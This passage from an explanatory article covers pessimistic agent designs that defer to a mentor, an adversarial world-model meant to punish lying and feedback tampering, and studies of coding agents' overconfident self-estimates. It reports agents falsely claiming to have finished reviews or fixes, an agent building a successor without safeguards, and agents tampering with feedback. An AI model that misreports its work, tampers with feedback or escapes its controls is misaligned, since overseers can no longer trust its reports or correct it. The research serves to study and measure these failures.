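| Hands over when | The mentor's prospects look better by a random amount, or the pessimistic value is 0 | The best predicted value is −1 or less, or a random exploration stretch begins |
| Mentors | One | One or more |
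| Performance | Eventually matches the mentor, with no rate | Regret of order T^(2/3 + ε) against the best mentor |
| Safety for an event E | Probability of at least 1 − (1 − β)/w_E | Certain if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C) |

The newer agent, from Golden Handcuffs, has a simpler design and a stronger safety guarantee. In the 2020 theorem, a more complicated world requires a higher β, because w_E includes the weight of the true world-model. The L required in Golden Handcuffs doesn't depend on how complicated the world is, because traps can be added to any program that fits the history. The 2020 agent is better if an overseer wants a report, because its pessimistic value is a lower bound that holds with a stated probability.

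### When a world-model stops predicting

A universal collection of programs includes some that stop producing output, so an agent that uses one needs a rule for the missing predictions. The usual rule treats the end of the output as the agent's death, after which it earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as total ignorance instead, so that any continuation is possible. They then consider an agent that calculates its average reward under the least favorable continuation. (The mathematical tool for this is the Choquet integral.)

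When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the two rules give the same value, because the worst continuation is a future without reward. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which they differ. One action always earns 1. Another earns 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the predictions end before the reward arrives. The reward at step t counts for 1/2^t of its size. Always taking the first action is worth 1. Always taking the second is worth 2/3 if the end of the predictions means death, with no further reward. But if 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst continuation still earns 1 at every step after the predictions end. Always taking the second action is then worth 4/3, so an agent that assumes the worst chooses the action that risks ending its predictions.

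This agent's caution therefore depends on the lowest reward it considers possible. Ebtekar and Cohen mention a variant of Golden Handcuffs that keeps the imagined rewards between 0 and 1 but counts every undefined reward as −L. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, setting L to 10 would reduce the second policy's value to −6.

Wyeth and Hutter don't think ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst. An agent could instead ignore the programs that have stopped and rescale the predictions of the rest. Designers who choose the pessimistic rule need a separate reason, such as the belief that a missed opportunity is easier to bear than a disaster.

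### An adversary that chooses the world-model

Neither agent is practical as defined. Cohen and Hutter's is manageable only with a very simple collection of world-models, and no program can compute Golden Handcuffs exactly. Both papers contain proofs but no experiments. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that existing machine learning can supply an approximation, because some researchers attribute the success of neural networks to how well they approximate the universal prediction that AIXI uses.

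In the 2020 michaelcohen post, Cohen imagined replacing the search over world-models with an adversary that looks for a simple model in which the agent's plan turns out badly. He develops the idea in a later LessWrong post, *safety cases for pessimism*. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) There, the adversary is a model trained to give the agent low rewards while keeping its error in predicting the recorded observations and rewards within a set margin of the best model's error. The agent then trains in the world this model simulates. A wider margin makes the agent more pessimistic.

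Cohen argues that such an agent won't lie. Designers can supply training data in which every lie led to the lowest reward. These data fit a world-model in which lies are punished only if people can recognize them, but also one in which all lies are punished. The adversary can choose the second even if the first is more probable. In that world, even subtle lies that no human has ever faced are punished. The same argument applies to tampering with feedback. Even if successful tampering would prevent any punishment in reality, the adversary can choose a world in which it doesn't.

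The first weak point is that the data may contain lies that went unnoticed and earned a reward. A model in which all lies lead to punishment will predict those cases badly. Suppose it gives a 1% chance to each reward that followed a lie, while the best model predicts those rewards perfectly. On the usual logarithmic scale, each such lie adds about 4.6 to the adversary's error, so an allowance of 20 covers four of them but not five. The adversary could make an exception for the kind of lie that went unnoticed, but the agent would then learn that this kind is safe. Tampering raises the same difficulty, because a successful attempt is one that produced a high reward. The argument is therefore strongest before any lie or tampering attempt has succeeded.

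A harder problem is that the adversary might not find the right model. In the 2020 theorem, the agent takes an exact minimum over a collection certain to contain the twin. A trained adversary only searches for low rewards, and it might learn to punish statements that resemble the recorded lies rather than lies in general. Cohen replies that no action is outside the agent's training, since the agent can try anything in the adversary's world. That is true of the agent's policy, but the adversary still has to predict the results of actions unlike any in its data. Conservative Q-learning lost much of its theoretical guarantee when large networks replaced tables, and Cohen warned in 2020 that approximations might ruin the safety results.

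The post also applies pessimism directly to reports, using the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out in 2021. An AI system guards a diamond, and designers use videos that people have labeled to train a reporter to answer whether the diamond is still there. Training might produce a reporter that translates the system's latent knowledge, or one that predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both match the labels, but a clever theft would fool the second. Cohen proposes training many reporters and raising the alarm if any of them reports that the diamond is missing. Designers could instead add a small penalty for answering that the diamond is there, so that a single reporter answers that it is missing whenever plausible reporters would disagree.

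This works if at least one of the reporters is accurate. But it also causes false alarms, because a reporter can match all the labels and still be wrong about unfamiliar but harmless scenes. An overseer would have to investigate each alarm, and more reporters will produce more alarms.

### Can one setting be both safe and useful?

Rohin Shah, who summarized the 2020 paper in the Alignment Newsletter, liked the idea of an agent that avoids drastic actions in new situations. But he doubted that a method without any knowledge of human values could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. An agent with a very high β, for example, might always defer to its mentor. He had the same doubt about impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing its surroundings too much.

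Cohen had conceded much of this in his post. He wrote that he didn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. A more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and it would almost certainly be less likely to outperform a human.

The performance theorem partly answers the objection. For any β below 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to 0, so it won't defer for ever. But this may take too long to be useful, and an agent that only matches its mentor does little more than save the mentor's time.

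Cohen and Hutter think their agent would often do better. A 99% pessimistic agent can act on any pattern it is at least 99% sure of, and they believe people very often miss such patterns in what they observe. Their argument is informal, and they say only experiments could settle the question for complex environments.

In *safety cases for pessimism*, Cohen also suggests being pessimistic about only some questions. An agent given a dataset of truths and lies could assume the worst about whether it is lying and use ordinary averages for everything else. It would then give little weight to the hypothesis that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays, which no record of ferry trips can fully rule out. This would make the agent more useful, but designers would have to name the dangers in advance, and the original agent was meant to protect against dangers that nobody had named. Cohen adds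 that too much pessimism fails safely, since an agent that refuses to act does no damage. Shah's doubt remains, because neither paper identifies a setting that is both safe and useful for a real task.

### What the mentor has to supply

The safety theorems cover only the actions the agent takes for itself. If a mentor causes a disaster, even by accident, the guarantee still formally holds. A mentor who is safe when working alone may be less safe after taking over from the agent in the middle of an unfamiliar task. Ebtekar and Cohen say this needs study, since each mentor inherits the results of what others have done.

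However, these designs require less of a mentor than some others do. In one earlier method, a human overseer has to recognize the agent's catastrophic actions in time to block them. A person may fail to see that a complicated sequence of actions will end badly, but would never have started such a sequence. Both of Cohen's designs rely on this, because the mentor only has to choose a safe action when asked.

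Under stronger assumptions, an agent can learn more from each request for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an agent acts alone if its situation is close to one in which it has already asked for help, and otherwise asks again. This requires a measure of distance under which an answer for one situation is a good guide to similar ones. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't need one. The 2025 paper's agent never sees rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers. It aims to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor does. In the additive version of this goal, the total irreversible damage beyond what the mentor would cause should shrink towards 0 as the planned length of the run grows. This is much stricter than the usual goal, which lets the total grow as long as the average per step shrinks.

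### Is "unprecedented" a good guide to "harmful"?

These theorems cover an event only if a program can recognize it from the agent's history and latest action, so they don't cover a harm if the agent has never observed anything related to it. The action must also cause the event immediately. Cohen points out that, for a harm E, "the agent takes an action that will probably cause E later" is itself an event, so the theorems can cover delayed harm. But recognizing this event may take much more computation than recognizing E, since the program has to predict the future.

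Designers need an upper limit on how complicated the harm is, though they don't need to define the harm itself. For Golden Handcuffs, an event whose shortest description is 100 bits longer than another's requires an L about 10^30 times as large. A power station shutting down may have a short description in terms of the agent's observations, but the agent gradually making its users worse at judging its advice probably doesn't. A value of L that guards against the first event may therefore permit the second.

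The theorems also treat good and bad events alike. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent may be unable to achieve a result that requires more skill than any mentor has, because success would be unprecedented. More capable or adventurous mentors would make more results possible, but someone would first have to establish that they were safe.

A step can be novel in the formal sense even when nothing has changed. A short program can recognize step 1,048,576, because that number is 2^20. With a large enough L, Golden Handcuffs has to hand over control at that step, even in the middle of a routine task. The number of such interruptions is limited, since the probabilities that measure novelty add up to less than 1 over a whole history. Most would do little harm, but they show that the agent responds to how easy a moment is to describe, whether or not it is dangerous.

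The opposite error is more serious. Once the mentor has caused an event, the 2020 theorem gives no assurance that the agent won't cause it too. If the mentor once deleted a log file for a good reason, deleting log files has a precedent. The theorem still covers narrower events, such as deleting a log file during a security investigation, but each added condition makes the description longer and requires a higher β.

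Ebtekar and Cohen also mention that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. Building the first one would be unprecedented, but the guarantee applies only if a short program can distinguish that event from ordinary programming. If the agent does build one, a mentor who takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

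## How well do current AI agents predict their own success?

Current agents predict their own success poorly. When researchers ask a language model how likely its work is to pass, its estimate is usually too high and gives little indication of which tasks it will solve. A cautious estimate from the model itself would be the lower bound that takes the least work to produce, because it needs no proof search, count of past trials or collection of world-models. But a developer would have to correct both problems, and the model's poor ability to distinguish tasks it will solve from those it will fail is much harder to correct than its overconfidence.

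### One hundred software repairs

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) reports the most direct test. It used 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software repairs that change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a second copy of each model estimated the chance of success. This rater could read and search the code but not run it. Before the attempt, it saw only the task and the code, and afterwards it also saw the finished patch. The rater had no memory of doing the work, so it was not quite an agent judging itself, but it had the same training as the agent and probably the same blind spots.

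| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

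Every average estimate is well above the true success rate. Overconfidence was also much more common than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 0.3. In the ordinary review of finished patches, an overseer who approved everything rated 0.7 or higher would have accepted 72% of the patches that failed.

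AUROC measures discrimination. A score of 0.62 means that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure 62% of the time, with ties counted as half. The 95% intervals are wide because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks, and all four include 0.50, the score expected from chance. For estimates made before the work, the interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude. For estimates made after it, the interval is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude.

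All three models scored slightly better before the work than after it, even though the later rater had more information. The differences are too small to be sure of, but Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch distracts the rater from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the rater gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, that nobody could know the setting's exact name without an outside reference. After reading the patch, the rater gave 82%, but the patch failed.

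A constant answer would have done better than any of these estimates. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. GPT's best score in the study was 0.31, but it would have scored 0.23 by stating 35% for every task. Claude's best was 0.26, against 0.20 for a constant 27%, and Gemini's was 0.51, against 0.17 for a constant 22%. But an agent can only give the right constant if someone has already measured how often it succeeds on tasks of that kind.

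### Doubt in the middle of a task

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when a quarter, half and three quarters of the work was done. Confidence fell as the work progressed on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, a pattern they call "cold feet". Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%.

The last of these figures is below Claude's true success rate of 27%, so by then Claude was pessimistic on average. But its AUROC was 0.52, which means the estimates barely separated successes from failures. Claude had lost slightly more confidence on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). An overseer who stopped every attempt with a low estimate would have stopped good attempts along with bad ones.

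Gemini was a partial exception. Its estimates became better at distinguishing successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the last. But they were still far too high, averaging 67%, about three times its success rate.

### Taking the lower of two estimates

A simple way to make an agent's report more pessimistic is to ask for two estimates and keep the lower one. Kaddour and colleagues did this with estimates made before and after the work. They measured the result by calibration error, which groups similar estimates and averages the gap between each group's predicted and actual success rates. Compared with using only the estimate made after the work, the error fell from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, but barely changed for Gemini, from 0.66 to 0.65.

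They conclude that when the two estimates disagree, the more cautious one is usually correct. This could be true without any insight on the model's part, because most of the tasks failed and the lower number was therefore usually closer to the truth. The ability to distinguish successes from failures did not improve either. The AUROC was 0.57 for GPT and 0.54 for Claude, slightly below that of the estimate made after the work.

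Keeping the higher estimate instead made calibration worse but raised the AUROC to 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, the best of any method for those two models. For Gemini it was 0.51. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Still, they are a reason to be wary of building caution into how estimates are combined, because the more cautious rule may discard information about which tasks are harder. A developer could rank tasks by whichever estimate best separates successes from failures, then lower the estimates.

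The lower estimate was not a lower bound either. It averaged 64% for GPT, 76% for Gemini and 53% for Claude, which was 26 to 54 points too high. Two estimates from one model can share the same errors, like the 20 networks that Kumar and colleagues tested.

Different models often made the same mistakes. Before starting the tasks, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of them, counting an estimate above 50% as a predicted success, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The overconfidence was not mainly due to models favoring their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The ratings were too high on average for every combination of rater and model that wrote the patch.

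### Shift and signal

The most successful prompt told the rater to look for bugs before giving a number. It cut GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.24, but raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

An improvement like this can happen in two ways. All the estimates may drop by about the same amount, which improves calibration if they were too high to begin with. Or the estimates may drop more for failing patches than for working ones, which also gives the overseer information about individual patches.

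The search for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by nearly the same amount on working patches (11 points) as on failing ones (12 points). Kaddour and colleagues also recalibrated GPT's original estimates with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve from stated probabilities to actual success rates. This reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search.

Platt scaling lowers the error to 0.01 but keeps the estimates in the same order, so GPT's AUROC stays at 0.58. When the estimates contain so little information, a good fit moves nearly all of them towards the overall success rate. The correction also depends on that rate, so if the agent moves to harder tasks, where it solves 10% instead of 35%, the corrected estimates will be too high again.

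The other two models did seem to get better at telling failing patches from working ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8, though neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The instructions to find bugs helped with one failing patch for the book catalogue Open Library, which was meant to make a search return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer with instructions to find bugs traced the data further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave it 25%.

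### Contracts worth one dollar

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems from BigCodeBench. The models then tried the problems in a separate session. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its estimate. All the models were overconfident, though most could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones better than chance. More capable models made better estimates only in the Claude family. The researchers then tested agents that act on their estimates, where bad estimates matter more.

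The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts, which it could accept or decline. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could solve half the problems, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, as would declining them all. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model could see the results of earlier contracts, and the researchers instructed it in the prompt to take past failures as evidence of overconfidence.

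The models' decisions were approximately rational, given their estimates. Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold in each model's choices at each level of winnings so far, and found that the models quite consistently accepted contracts above it and declined those below it. The thresholds also implied some risk aversion, since the models generally required better than even odds. The estimates were the weak point. Suppose a model gives every contract an 80% chance of success. By its own figures, each is worth 80 cents minus 20 cents, or 60 cents, so it makes sense to accept. But if half of them fail, the gains and losses cancel and the model earns nothing.

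Here the reported estimate was a good predictor of the choice, even though an agent can report one figure and choose by another. The models gave the estimate and the decision in the same reply, however, which may have made the two more consistent than they would otherwise be.

Some models earned more as they gained experience. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. The models that improved most did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and much less by getting better at predicting which ones they would succeed at.

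Simply lowering an agent's estimates can therefore earn it money, but only if it already has some ability to tell which problems it can solve. An agent that accepts half the contracts and solves 70% of those earns 40 cents per contract accepted, or 20 cents per contract offered. If it picked its half at random, it would solve 50% of them and earn nothing. Greater caution helped Sonnet because its estimates, though much too high, tended to be higher for the problems it could solve.

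In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer repairs from SWE-bench Verified, which is related to SWE-bench Pro but easier, and estimated their chance of success after every command. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, and the gap between estimate and result widened. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without.

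This is the reverse of the "cold feet" that Kaddour and colleagues observed in Claude. The two experiments used different tasks and models. They also differed in who gave the estimate. In the Barkan experiment it was the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to read the unfinished attempt. An agent may be more confident in a plan while carrying it out than an outside reader would be.

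### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. Some of the newer models overestimate their own success less on average, and at least one tends to underestimate it.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked several AI agents to score their own work from 0 to 100. The agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, and hidden tests determined the true score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, and their scores had little to do with how well a particular attempt had gone. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored itself too high, giving itself scores in the mid-90s on several attempts that earned less than 50. Claude Opus 5 usually scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave itself 86 for two attempts that earned 99.5 and 96.7.

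Opus 5 may have underestimated its results more because its work improved than because it became better at predicting them. Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average, and Opus 5 passed about 97%. A model that always predicted 86% would overestimate its pass rate by 21 points at Opus 4.8's level and underestimate it by 11 points at Opus 5's, which is close to what happened.

The hardest case, the source code of the programming language PHP, supports this reading. Both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol detected that the work had gone badly and lowered their predicted scores to about 70. The true scores were 7 and 14.5. Opus 5 usually underestimates its score, but it overestimated on this attempt, where an overseer most needed a valid lower bound.

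The same experiments show a similar pattern in predictions of time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted that most tasks would take them about an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, and its forecasts were about four times too long. Neither model's forecasts varied much with the actual length of the task, so Opus 4.8's forecasts looked good only because its average time happened to be close to what both models guessed.

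Other measurements from 2026 still find overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) asks models to estimate their chance of success before they begin a command-line task. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same bias with three ways of asking for confidence. It concludes that the answers are useful for ranking but need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities.

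The average gap has probably narrowed for the best models, from 34–55 points in Kaddour's review of finished patches to about 20 or less for some newer models. The comparison is rough, because models estimated their chance of success in one study and the share of tests passed in the other. There is much less evidence that newer models are better at recognizing which of their attempts will fail.

The self-scores in *AgentTime* also cover no models newer than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic released two newer models in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment of a biology exercise, which describes Mythos 5.2 as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because the model overestimated how new its ideas were. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns the model's judgement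 of its ideas rather than of its chance of finishing a task.

### False claims of finished work

Agents can misreport what they have already done, even though the evidence is in their own record and, unlike a forecast, the report doesn't depend on an uncertain future. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

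The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and more capable models were no more honest about what they had skipped. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The study has only five scenarios, and the researchers designed them to be demanding, so rates in everyday use may be lower.

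In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents, and 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database error, but the user restarted the server and got the same error because the new routine was discarding every command it was supposed to run.

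Developers now measure this behavior themselves. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" for its Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors of GPT-5.6. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

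That is a large improvement on one test, but on the file reviews Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. The two tests measure different things, so an overseer can't assume that a low rate in one setting will carry over to another. Progress has not been steady, either. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

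OpenAI's headline figures are harder to use here because they cover misbehavior in general, and an agent could overstep less often but still exaggerate its success just as much. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. It later reported that GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks.

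### What a pessimistic report has to add

A developer can easily lower an agent's estimates of its own success. Subtracting 40 points from every estimate, keeping the lower of two answers, or fitting a curve to past results would all do it, but none of these methods identifies which patch an overseer should reject.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 repairs and 35 of them work. As before, a working patch is worth 1 and a broken one −3, so the overseer approves a patch only if its chance of working exceeds 0.75. One version of the agent reports 0.35 for every patch. It is perfectly calibrated, but the overseer approves nothing. Another version reports 0.9 for 30 patches, of which 27 work, and 0.11 for the other 70, of which 8 work. It has the same average and is just as well calibrated, but the overseer can approve 30 patches and gain 27 − 9 = 18. Recalibration can't turn the first version into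 the second, because it gives patches with the same original estimate the same new estimate.

The second version has an AUROC of about 0.86. The best AUROC in Kaddour's study was 0.68, and even that came from keeping the more optimistic of two estimates.

Some of the missing information may already be in the models' internal states. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter model to predict success on three kinds of programming task, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84. Predictions based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words scored only 0.56 to 0.63. Using internal states requires a set of past attempts with known outcomes and access to the model's internals, which users of commercial agents rarely have.

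Developers can also train an agent to give better estimates, but these may still not be good enough for an overseer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training taught an agent to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

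## Can language-model agents be trained to rate themselves conservatively?

Developers can train an agent to give lower and more accurate estimates of its own success, but a low estimate isn't necessarily a lower bound. The usual training reward compares the agent's estimate with the result of a single attempt. A reward based on one attempt can't teach an agent to report how unsure it is about its chance of success, but a reward based on several attempts at the same task can. Recent experiments have trained agents to state only a probability of success. In the most detailed experiment, the agent's calibration improved much more than its ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

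### What a reward for forecasts can elicit

Suppose an agent states a probability c that its patch will pass. Let Y be 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails. The Brier reward is 1 − (c − Y)². If the true chance of passing is p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, so the agent does best by setting c equal to p. A reward that is highest on average when the forecaster states its true belief is called a proper scoring rule. This reward also discourages overconfidence, since an agent that says 0.8 when such patches pass half the time loses an average of 0.09 per report compared with saying 0.5.

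A developer who wants caution might triple the penalty for overclaims, meaning the penalty that applies when the patch fails. The average penalty is then p(1 − c)² + 3(1 − p)c², which is lowest at

c = p / (3 − 2p)

When the true chance is 0.8, the best report is now about 0.57, because the new penalty divides the odds by three, from 4 to 1 down to 4 to 3. Anyone who knows the penalty can multiply the odds by three and recover 0.8. The shaded report therefore contains no new information, and it leaves the ranking of patches and the AUROC unchanged. An overseer who didn't know about the shading and still required a reported chance of 0.75 would approve only patches with a true chance above 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.9 and leaving the reports unshaded would have had the same effect.

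The shading also doesn't depend on how much the agent knows. It turns 0.8 into 0.57 whether the agent has made a kind of repair 400 times or 4 times. A lower confidence bound would be close to 0.8 in the first case and far below it in the second.

Developers can use quantile loss, also called pinball loss, to train an agent to report a low estimate on tasks with graded results, such as the share of tests that a program passes. For the 5% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit by which the report exceeds the result and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the report lowers the penalty by 0.05 per unit when the result is above it and raises the penalty by 0.95 per unit when the result is below it. On average, these effects balance when 5% of results fall below the report. If every share between 60% and 100% is equally likely, the best report is 62%.

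A low quantile bounds the result of one attempt, whereas value is the average result. A gamble that saves either 10 hours of work or none, with equal chance, has a 5% quantile of 0 even if the agent knows that the average is exactly 5. The overseer can't tell whether a low quantile comes from a risk the agent understands well or from the agent's ignorance.

Quantile loss is even less useful for pass-or-fail tasks. The 5% quantile is 0 if the patch fails more than 5% of the time and 1 if it fails less often. An agent would report 0 whether its chance of success was 10% or 90%. At 96% it would report 1, which isn't a lower bound because the expected value is 0.96.

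### Why one outcome per task is not enough

Suppose an agent receives two batches of repairs. It knows that every repair in the first batch has a 0.6 chance of passing. In the second, half the repairs have a 0.9 chance and the other half have a 0.3 chance, but the agent can't tell which are which. An honest lower bound would be 0.6 for the first batch and 0.3 for the second.

A reward based on one outcome per repair can't favor both reports. Any report earns one amount if the patch passes and another if it fails, and patches from both batches pass 60% of the time. Each report therefore earns the same average reward in both batches, so if 0.3 is the best report for the second batch, it is also best for the first.

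*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that one popular training method teaches a learner to report certainty even when it has little data. Suppose a learner sees some tosses of a coin and reports a probability distribution over the coin's chance of heads. The method penalises each possible chance by how badly it predicts the tosses, then averages these penalties over the reported distribution. With a squared penalty, this average equals the penalty for the distribution's mean plus the distribution's variance, so reporting any uncertainty increases the penalty. After 3 heads in 5 tosses, the learner minimises its penalty by reporting that the chance is certainly 0.6, just as it would after 3,000 heads in 5,000. A lower bound taken from its report would therefore equal its best estimate.

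Some designers add a term that rewards a spread-out distribution. This stops the false certainty, but the amount of doubt the agent reports then depends on the weight the designer gives the term.

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude that no loss function seems to reward honesty about this kind of doubt the way proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities. Under certain conditions, their theorem also rules out losses for which an honest report only ties for best. That is too strong, because the Brier penalty applied to the average of the reported distribution meets one of these conditions and does produce a tie. But a tie gives the agent no reason to reveal its doubt, so the conclusion still holds for an overseer who wants a lower bound.

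### What repeated attempts add

Two attempts at each repair are enough to distinguish the batches, given a large enough number of repairs.

| Result of two attempts | Every repair at 0.6 | Half at 0.9, half at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 36% | 45% |
| One passes | 48% | 30% |
| Both fail | 16% | 25% |

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a training method. Its example is a model that gives a 50% chance that an X-ray shows a bone in need of a cast. The scan may be truly ambiguous, or the model may be unable to tell a clear yes from a clear no. One doctor's label per scan can't separate these cases, but two independent labels can, because two doctors would disagree only about an ambiguous scan.

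Ahdritz and colleagues' model predicts a mixture of probabilities, such as "half at 0.9 and half at 0.3", which they compare with several independent outcomes for each case. If the two match, a developer can calculate a range that contains the true probability for, say, 95% of the cases that share a prediction. The bottom of that range could serve as a pessimistic report with a stated coverage rate (the share of bounds that are valid). The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of outcomes per case. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that some outcomes, such as a patient's health, happen only once. The same is true when a coding agent deletes a live database, although it can retry a repair in an isolated copy of a program.

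Repeated attempts also give a bound for a single task. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5 of 6 attempts. If its true chance of success were 0.42, it would still do at least this well about 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 0.42, about half the observed rate of 0.83. With 50 successes in 60 attempts, the bound would be about 0.73. Six successes in 6 attempts give a bound of only 0.61, and an agent needs 11 in a row to exceed the 0.75 that the overseer requires.

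A developer could combine repeated attempts with quantile loss. With very many attempts at each repair, the share that pass is close to the true chance of success, so the agent has a graded result to predict. The best reports at the 5% level are then 0.6 for the first batch and 0.3 for the second. With only six attempts per repair, chance alone makes some shares very low, and the best reports fall to 0.33 and 0, which are valid but loose lower bounds.

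### Training a small agent on its own outcomes

Some training methods, such as group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), already have the agent make several attempts at each task. GRPO reinforces the attempts that did better than their group's average. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. At every step, the agent wrote an action and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that it would eventually complete the task. The main version of the reward, the Brier reward, compared this number with the final outcome. The agent worked in ALFWorld (the simulated household), TextWorld (text-based games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop).

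Hathidara first trained the agent on recorded attempts. The agent's AUROC rose in all three environments. The 10% of steps where it was most confident were about 4.3 times as likely as an average step to come from a successful attempt, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before training.

| Environment | Untrained AUROC | Trained AUROC | AUROC from step number and output length alone | Trained AUROC after adjusting for both |
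|---|---|---|---|---|
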